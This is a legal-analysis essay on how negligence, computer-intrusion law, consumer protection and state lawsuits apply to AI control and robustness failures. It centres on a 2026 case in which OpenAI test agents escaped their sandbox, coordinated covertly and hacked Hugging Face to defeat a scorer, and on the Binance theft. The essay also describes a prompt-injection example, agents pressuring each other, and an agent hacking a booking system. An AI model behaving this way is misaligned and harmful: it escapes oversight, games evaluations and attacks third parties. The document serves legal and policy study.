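# Legal instruments for AI control and robustness failures

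## Control failures, robustness failures and the law's basic tools

Legal instruments for AI control and robustness failures are the laws, official powers and private rights that people can use to prevent such failures or hold someone responsible for the harm afterwards. They range from old tools, such as lawsuits for negligence, to recent ones, such as a duty to report serious incidents to a government office. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold for what counts as one. Companies now run these models as agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, with access to files, programs and accounts. An agent can therefore cause harm directly, while a chatbot can usually cause harm only if a person acts on its words.

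A control failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set, or resists correction. A robustness failure occurs when an AI system behaves wrongly because it receives unusual inputs or an attacker manipulates it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of a control failure, also describes a much smaller one. During training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. No outsider had interfered. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) gives company managers an example of a robustness failure in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*. An AI assistant is summarising a document from a business partner in which someone has hidden an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant mistakes this hidden instruction, which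 security specialists call a prompt injection, for an order from its employer.

The two examples put different people in front of a court. Everyone whose conduct matters in the copied-software case works for one company, so the dispute would turn on what limits that company set and how well it enforced them. In the customer-list case there is a wrongdoer outside. The company will point at the attacker, and the court has to decide whether the attack was foreseeable enough that the company should have guarded against it. The attacker may also be anonymous or in a country that ignores foreign judgments, and then the only defendant within reach is a business that was itself deceived. (Some robustness failures have no attacker at all, as when snow covers a road sign and a driving system misreads it. Those look more like ordinary product defects.)

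### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models left their isolated test environment and, without any human telling them to, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without some of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

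The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Each agent was one running copy of a model working on one task. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks, some with very large reasoning budgets, began to trade advice on an improvised message board that they were not supposed to have. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

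A research model that OpenAI kept for its own use did most of this. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. On 21 July OpenAI described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it specified that the model was a prototype it had never intended for the public, and that it had since deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's wording matters in law because many rules written for products start to apply only when somebody puts a product on the market. Lawyers and policy researchers use the term "internal deployment" when a company uses a model internally without releasing it.

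OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's technical report, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to agents on the board, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. By 8 July it had rebuilt the affected service, and it resumed testing. OpenAI now concedes that the people who led that response did not understand what the message board was or what the agents were doing with it. It also admits in its technical report that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A court trying to establish what OpenAI knew in early July would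 have to decide whether to count the knowledge of the team that saw the board in May or that of the managers who did not hear about it.

The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it that week and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, by Forlini's account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, its investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI staff that the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

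Relying on lawsuits alone is risky because a victim has to name a defendant before it can sue. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it could not tell whether the attacker's agents ran on a commercial model or an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It could name a defendant within a week because OpenAI came forward.

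The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents read 956 secrets stored in its systems. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many other companies. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

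Within about four hours of meeting on the board, the agents had a method for producing the answer to any task in the benchmark. According to Greenblatt's summary, they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the intrusion could not have raised any agent's score.

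One agent wrote in its reasoning that using the leaked credentials was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. That sentence is useful evidence of where the limits lay and of what a monitor reading along at the time could have caught, though it is not a confession, because an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be guilty of anything. When another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of agents adopting one another's goals without enough distrust. It looks like a robustness failure inside a control failure, because the pressure came from a message that the agent had no reason to obey. The two categories describe how a failure starts, and a long incident can contain both.

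### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history.

The attackers spent months preparing, according to Binance's own report, which Landymore (2026) retells in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. In June an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets, the software that holds and moves the coins, wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common utility for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallet team. They approached another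 engineer through a genuine job-hunting site, posing as a company with a vacancy, and staged interviews with a fake human resources officer and a fake chief executive. In September the second engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code that let the attackers run commands on the machine.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, explains in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that on 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they emptied the wallets. Binance says the private keys, the secret codes that normally authorise a transfer, never leaked.

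An attacker can hijack such a tool in two ways, which lead to different defendants. The attacker can feed it deceptive text that it mistakes for a legitimate order, as in the customer list example, or take over an employee's account and give plain commands, which the tool carries out as it would for the employee. Deceptive text exposes a weakness in the model, for which its developer may be liable. If a hijacked account was enough, attention shifts to Binance, which decided what the tool could access and whose commands it would follow. 이 warns companies that checking who has logged in does not establish that the company allows the work they are doing. In both versions an outsider turns the system against its owner, which is why the theft serves here as the robustness case.

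Early commentators thought AI mattered a great deal in the theft. On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that the commentator Eric Schiffer had warned of a coming wave of AI attacks, which he believed the theft signalled. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." Segal disagrees, arguing that the poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission were all classic methods: "None of it required a model." Segal thinks the novelty is that the victim's own AI took part.

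Binance's account fits Segal's reading better. Schiffer spoke before the company had published it, and Zhao's remark is about hacking in general, which may well be getting easier even if this theft does not prove it. The coding tool in June was bait, and no AI system malfunctioned there. Landymore speculates that AI may have fabricated the personal photographs that the false recruiters shared. That leaves one step, on 20 October, as a possible AI failure. On causation, a court would ask whether the theft would have happened anyway if the tool used in that step had refused. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and had shown that they could get into others by ordinary means, so a developer defending the case would have a decent argument that it would. But the attackers did use the tool, and a company cannot usually escape liability by showing that they might have found another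 way in.

Binance has borne most of the loss. The exchange reported that it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). If that share is by value, roughly $127 million had still not been replenished by then. In November the FBI announced that the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency.

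### From developer to deployer to user

An AI model usually involves several parties. The developer is the company that trains it. The deployer is the company or person that puts it to use, often inside its own product. The user gives it tasks. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model, the bank is the deployer and the customer typing questions is the user. Third parties are people who never chose to deal with the system but may be harmed by it.

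The developer, deployer and user each know and control different things. The developer decides how to train the model and what it will refuse. The deployer decides which accounts and databases it can access. The user sees what it does in use. When something goes wrong, each of them can plausibly blame the next, and contracts between them often settle in advance who pays. 이 advises deployers to agree with their AI supplier on how soon it must give notice of an incident, which records it must hand over, who repairs weaknesses and how the two will share damages. Such a clause binds only the parties to it. Under South Korea's data protection law, as 이 explains, a company that handles personal data must keep it secure and must supervise any outside AI company to which it delegates the work. Buying the AI from a famous supplier does not excuse the company from these duties. A hack does not automatically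 make the company liable; the dispute will be over whether its precautions matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, because it trained the models, deployed them and set their tasks. It therefore has no other company in those roles to blame, and Hugging Face is a third party with respect to the models. In the Binance case, the exchange was the deployer and its engineers were the users. The developer was whoever trained the model underlying the tool, which may or may not have been Binance. Binance was also the main victim, so the case is a poor fit for any instrument designed to protect outsiders from companies.

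### The legal vocabulary

Civil law settles who owes what to whom. Criminal law punishes, demands stronger proof, and for most serious offences requires that the accused meant to do the act or knew about it. The thieves who robbed Binance clearly committed crimes, though they may be hard to arrest. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion into its systems to the police. But OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until a week after the breach, so an offence of deliberately breaking into a computer fits its conduct poorly.

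Governments can bring civil cases as well. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's attorney general accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, an old term for conduct that endangers the community. The state wants an injunction, which is a court order to change how the company operates, and disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of the wrongful conduct. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

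The most important distinction in civil law here is between fault and strict liability. Under fault liability, the defendant pays only if it did something wrong. The most common form is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts in many countries apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives, and to certain defective products. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would rely on the alert of 27 June and the decision to carry on testing. OpenAI would answer that it opened a security incident on 5 July and rebuilt the affected service within days, and that no company had seen agents behave like this before. Under strict liability, neither argument would matter. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI's models caused its losses, which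 OpenAI has already admitted in substance.

Claimants can plead negligence and strict liability in the same suit. In June 2026, before either of the two incidents, Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists both theories among the state's claims. Florida asks for damages, an injunction, disgorgement and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. Civil penalties are fines that go to the state, whether or not anyone can show a loss.

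Compensatory damages make good the victim's loss, and punitive damages may be added to punish the defendant or deter others. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and compensatory damages would cover costs of that kind. They would not reflect what the same agents could have done inside a hospital or a bank, which is the comparison Forlini draws. Safety engineers call an event a near miss when it did little or no harm but could have done much more. The Hugging Face case did some real harm, but much of its importance lies in the greater harm it could have done, and there is no obvious way to price that into compensation. In the Binance case, the loss is enormous and easy to count, but it is hard to find someone other than the thieves who ought to pay it.

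Lawyers also sort instruments by when they apply. Ex ante instruments, such as rules, licences and audits, apply before any harm occurs, and ex post instruments, such as damages and penalties, apply afterwards. The distinction is not strict, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and a report on an accident can lead to new rules.

### Six families of instrument

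- Liability makes those who are legally responsible for a harm pay for it.
- Product-safety rules set requirements that a company must meet before it sells a product and for as long as the product is in use.
- Government licences forbid a company to train or release certain models without official permission.
- Independent audits bring in people from outside the company to check its systems and its claims about their safety.
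- Mandatory incident reporting obliges companies to tell an authority about failures, in some schemes including near misses.
- Intellectual property rights let the owner of a protected work or invention grant permission to use it on stated conditions, which can include conditions about safety, and sue anyone who uses it without permission.

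## Relying on existing law

Courts can hear cases about AI without an AI-specific statute, because negligence, consumer protection and computer intrusion laws apply to companies in general. Some American officials think these laws are enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

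Relying on existing law has several advantages. The duty to take reasonable care already covers whatever a company does next, whereas a rule written for the chatbots of 2024 might not have covered the agents of 2026. The developer usually knows most about its own model, so the threat of damages falls on the company best placed to prevent the harm. A court can also order a company to hand over internal documents. Existing law also doesn't require Congress to act. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, sees "complete political gridlock in Washington" and suggests that firms like his can do some of the work of public enforcers.

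Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and negligence is its most general claim. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits AI developers better than the stricter rules many scholars prefer, for two main reasons. Negligence covers conduct that rules about products may miss, such as risky internal deployment or a failure to protect a model from theft. It also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its maker, so that the threat of damages does not drive useful models off the market.

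But Ramakrishnan disagrees with Bessent and Sacks on whether lawsuits can replace regulation. The article ends by calling for government rules before harm occurs, and treats lawsuits as a backstop.

### Negligence step by step

A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

A duty of care is easy to establish when the risk is physical injury or property damage. Anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of such harm, including an AI developer, has to take reasonable care.

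Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The best-known way of assessing it comes from a 1947 case in which the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave the barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

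Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on better isolation for its tests, cutting the chance of a $100 million loss to outsiders from 10% to 2%. The expected loss would fall from $10 million to $2 million. Because that $8 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, a developer that omits the safeguard is negligent and owes the full $100 million if the omission causes the loss. A second safeguard might cost $3 million and lower the chance from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million, so a reasonable developer may omit it, and the victims bear the loss if the accident then happens.

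The answer depends heavily on the probabilities. If the first safeguard had lowered the chance from 5% to 1%, it would have saved $4 million, and the developer could have skipped it without fault. Shipowners in 1947 knew roughly how often barges came adrift, but no one has comparable records for AI agents. Juries seldom work through the formula anyway; they hear evidence about what a careful company would have done and decide whether the developer did it.

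In the Hugging Face case, a court applying Hand's test would count the value of testing the models at full strength in OpenAI's favour, so Hugging Face would do better to propose a less burdensome precaution. After the alert of 27 June led staff to agents on the message board, OpenAI could have paused the test until somebody understood what the board was for, which would have delayed the test somewhat. L, which counts against OpenAI, covers every loss that a careful company would have foreseen, including a break-in at a hospital. A court could therefore find OpenAI careless partly because of harm that never happened, although it would award compensation only for harm that did.

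Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough to make it fair for the defendant to pay. OpenAI can hardly dispute that its agents did the damage, but Hugging Face would have to show that the particular precaution it says OpenAI should have taken would have stopped them. Pausing the test on 27 June would probably have done so, because the agents did not break into Hugging Face until the second week of July.

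Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Without the law, a developer might have argued that the agent's own decision broke the causal chain between the company's carelessness and the harm. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability in the ordinary way.

### Four obstacles

Hugging Face's biggest difficulty may be the kind of loss it suffered. Courts generally impose no duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant's body or property. They worry that liability would otherwise have no limit. If a ship damages a bridge, for example, the bridge's owner can sue, but thousands of businesses on either side may also lose a week's trade. The rule has exceptions, mostly where the parties already have a special relationship. Courts treat purely emotional injury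 similarly.

This leaves what Ramakrishnan calls a remedial black hole for AI agents. If a human salesman cheated a customer, he would be liable for fraud. But if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that does the same, the agent is not a legal person, the developer did not intend the fraud, and ordinary negligence law gives the developer no duty to protect the customer from financial loss. Stanciuc reports a similar complaint from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and existing law might hold nobody responsible.

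Whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty depends largely on whether a court regards the servers that Hugging Face had to rebuild as damaged property. If it does, the ordinary duty applies. If it instead treats the loss as only wages and consultants' fees, OpenAI could argue that it owed no duty. Under either view, a business that lost sales because it could not download a model that week would have a much weaker claim than Hugging Face.

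Fault is harder to prove when a model consists of a vast quantity of numbers that nobody can read. Training produced those numbers, so a claimant's expert cannot show a jury a faulty line that an engineer wrote, and has to look for carelessness in how people handled the model. Axios reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects claimants will have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry's norms are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University is less concerned. Lior argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Most claimants will have less evidence than there is in the Hugging Face case, where the agents wrote down much of their reasoning and OpenAI published a technical report.

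A defendant is also liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's suit in November 2026, calls it "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. An earlier episode may help the state. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages in May 2026, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. This would be powerful evidence of foreseeability if people at OpenAI understood in May what had happened, but much weaker evidence if they worked it out only in the autumn.

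Each incident makes foreseeability easier to prove. OpenAI has since admitted to California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whatever a court decides about the events of July 2026, a developer whose agents break out of a test in 2027 will have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen this.

Long causal chains are the remaining obstacle. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and it would be hopeless to work out each one's share of the damage, but nobody needs to because they all belonged to one company. Each agent's share would matter a great deal if the agents belonged to different companies. For example, a travel agency's agent might ask an airline's agent for help, the airline's agent might pass the task to a payment company's agent, and a stranger's account might end up empty. Each company could say that its own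 agent behaved sensibly given the message it received, and the stranger would need all three companies' records to show otherwise.

### A wider duty and a malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that judges could make without a new statute. The first would address the remedial black hole by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not behave in ways that would amount to a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did the same. This duty would cover economic and emotional injury as well as physical harm. A cheated customer could then sue the developer of the sales agent, but would still have to prove that the developer had been careless, so developers would not be liable for everything their agents do.

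The change would help Hugging Face considerably. Breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a human does it, so OpenAI would have a duty to prevent its models from doing it, even if the only loss were money. Ramakrishnan sometimes describes the duty as applying to the release of agents, and OpenAI never released the main model. But Ramakrishnan also counts internal deployment among the risks that negligence ought to cover, and it would be odd to require less care with a model that is too dangerous to sell than with one that is released.

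The second change, a malfunction doctrine, would make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let a jury infer carelessness from some accidents without further evidence. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by does not have to explain how it got loose. Ramakrishnan would extend this inference to models that behave in a clearly flawed way. A claimant who proved the malfunction could go to the jury without expert testimony about what the developer had done wrong. In a bolder version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

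Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, or behaviour that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. The last is very close to what is meant by a control failure. The Hugging Face attack would qualify as a malfunction under any of these definitions.

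In the worst cases, as Ramakrishnan concedes, a claimant would probably find enough evidence of carelessness anyway. The benefit is mostly financial, because a claimant who can reach a jury without paying for a year of expert analysis is more likely to sue and can expect a better settlement.

We infer carelessness from a falling barrel because barrels seldom fall when people are careful, but it is much less clear that models seldom misbehave when developers are careful. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it told California that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If careful developers also have malfunctions, a jury that infers fault from the malfunction alone will sometimes hold a company liable when it did nothing wrong, and the rule begins to resemble strict liability. The milder version of the rule reduces this risk because the developer can still show the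 jury its precautions.

### What the chatbot lawsuits have settled

The first large group of negligence suits over language models concerns their conversations with users. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims. Ramakrishnan takes that as early evidence that claimants in such cases will be able to find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle Garcia and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

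The parents of a 16-year-old filed Raine v. OpenAI in California in August 2025. The suit makes similar allegations about ChatGPT and appears to still be pending. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In other cases the victim never used the chatbot. First County Bank v. OpenAI, for example, concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT, according to the complaint, endorsed his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

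OpenAI's defence in one such case suggests what it might argue in others. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

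These cases only partly resemble control failures. In a chatbot case the injury is physical, so the duty of care is familiar to courts, but causation is hard to prove because a person made the final decision. In the Hugging Face case the agents acted directly, so causation is simple, but the duty is harder to establish. Free speech is a serious issue when words caused the harm and almost irrelevant when stolen credentials did. The question of breach, however, carries over. If a developer trained a chatbot to steer suicidal users towards help and it encouraged suicide instead, the chatbot acted outside the limits its developer set. A ruling on how much testing and monitoring a careful developer owes its users would therefore also be useful to Hugging Face, but so far the courts have mostly decided which claims may go ahead.

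### The law against computer intrusion

Prosecutors could readily charge a person who did what OpenAI's agents did under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the Act. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue, and "loss" includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face could therefore recover these costs, which negligence law may not cover.

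The Act is difficult to apply here because it punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI intended its agents to attack only the targets inside its test.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a way round this. One clause of the Act covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and they argue that a company does this if it switches off safeguards, tells a powerful model to find security flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They rely on two precedents. In United States v. Morris (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread further than he had meant and damaged computers across a network. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a court allowed a claim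 over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the clause requires intentional entry even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris intended his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche intended its update to reach the car, though neither intended the harm that followed. OpenAI, by contrast, did not intend the entry. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that the agents' intentions count as the company's or that staff who let the test continue knew it would lead to the entry. OpenAI's account that its responders were confused makes the second hard to prove.

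The Act works much better when a company deliberately sends its agent somewhere. The lawyer Zefang Wu recounts that in March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers. According to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, the judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Act, and the case has gone to an appeals court. The agent did what Perplexity wanted, so nobody had to determine the agent's intent. For the same reason, the case does little to help a victim of a control failure.

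The Institute for Law & AI seems right that prosecutors should test the existing Act in court and that Congress should also amend it to cover expressly developers and deployers who *recklessly* cause unauthorised access through AI agents. OpenAI would then be liable if it had consciously ignored a serious risk that its agents would get out, and the case would centre on the warnings of May and June. A company that was merely careless would still not be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill with a standard closer to negligence. As Stanciuc summarises it, a developer would be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict how well its models can hack.

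The government has promised to use the Act as it stands, and an executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis is a good defence to a charge of recklessness. If this advice made someone consider the risks more carefully before approving a test, that would be a modest success for the law.

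The thieves who stole from Binance plainly violated the Act, but they are out of reach. Lawfare has published an argument that manipulating an AI system can itself be hacking under the Act, which would matter if the thieves misled the AI tool with deceptive text. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, however, finds that a law written for human intruders fits such attacks badly. Binance cannot use the Act against whoever built the tool, because the Act expressly rules out private claims for negligently designed software.

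### Regulators and state attorneys general

Public enforcers can avoid some of these obstacles because they do not have to show that they lost anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

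A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, such as how closely a company watches its models. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness standard resembles Hand's test, but because it covers likely injury, the FTC can act before the injury happens. The penalty is weak, since for a first violation the FTC can usually obtain an order to change the practice but no fine.

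State attorneys general have similar powers and have been quicker to sue. Axios reports that more than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face incident. On 14 October eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. The suits therefore belong mostly with the chatbot cases.

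California's suit of 16 November directly concerns control failures. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC described it as apparently the first suit by a state over the Hugging Face incident. It rests on two laws. Under one, the state's Unfair Competition Law, the California Attorney General argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Because this claim depends on what the company promised, the state does not have to explain how the models work or what kind of loss Hugging Face suffered. However, a developer could avoid such a claim by promising less, without making anyone safer.

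The other claim, public nuisance, addresses the danger itself but is less certain to succeed. A public nuisance has to threaten the community, and Hugging Face is one private company. This is presumably why the state emphasizes the 80 other losses of control and argues that any system connected to the internet could be next. If the court agrees, it can order OpenAI to change how it tests, which would do more to prevent a repetition than compensating Hugging Face for its invoices. The judge would then be supervising an AI laboratory's security, which few judges are trained to do.

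Investigations also depend on companies' cooperation. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court can compel further disclosure, but that takes time.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no damages, and argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under this law must show that they lost money or property. Campaigning organisations can sometimes meet this requirement by proving they diverted staff and funds to deal with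 the problem, but the defendants will certainly contest it.

The federal administration has also issued warnings. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, or face consequences that Eastland describes as unspecified. Eastland also quotes legal experts who doubt that existing law would give the federal government much of a case. Companies have every reason to take a White House warning seriously, but it does not give victims a legal basis to sue.

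### Dividing the bill

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user had not asked it to hack anything. The business that supplied the agent may have given it too much freedom, and the developer may have trained it to be too persistent. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

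When several parties are at fault, an American jury usually gives each a percentage. Suppose an AI agent causes an outsider to lose $10 million, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the deployer. In some states each pays only its own share, so if the deployer is bankrupt, the victim gets only the developer's $3 million. Other states, including California for economic losses, let the victim collect the full $10 million from either defendant, which can then try to recover the other's share. In those states, victims have reason to sue a rich developer even when most of the fault lies elsewhere.

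Contracts can change who pays in the end. If the deployer pays the victim the full $10 million, it would normally claim $3 million back from the developer. But if the two had signed a contract capping the developer's liability at $1 million, the deployer would recover only that amount and bear the other $9 million, however the jury had divided the fault. The victim never signed the contract and can still sue the developer directly. The cap hurts only the deployer, which is often the smaller company and had little chance to negotiate.

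Such caps probably do not apply between OpenAI and Hugging Face, since they likely have no contract covering the test. OpenAI could still try to share the blame. It might bring in the company whose software handled the test's only link to the outside world, because OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in that software. It could also argue that Hugging Face's own security was poor. If a jury put 20% of the fault on Hugging Face, Hugging Face's damages would fall by 20%. Neither argument seems likely to reduce what OpenAI owes by much, since OpenAI chose the software and gave the agents access to it.

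Binance's position is far worse. An employer answers for its employees' carelessness at work, so the two engineers' downloads count against the exchange, as do the permissions it gave its AI tool. If the thieves needed only a hijacked account, the tool obeyed what looked like an authorised user, and there was no malfunction from which a jury could infer fault. If the thieves used deceptive text, Binance has a better case against the developer, but the developer will answer that this weakness is well known. Cornell Policy Review quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", and a careful deployer would have limited what the tool could reach.

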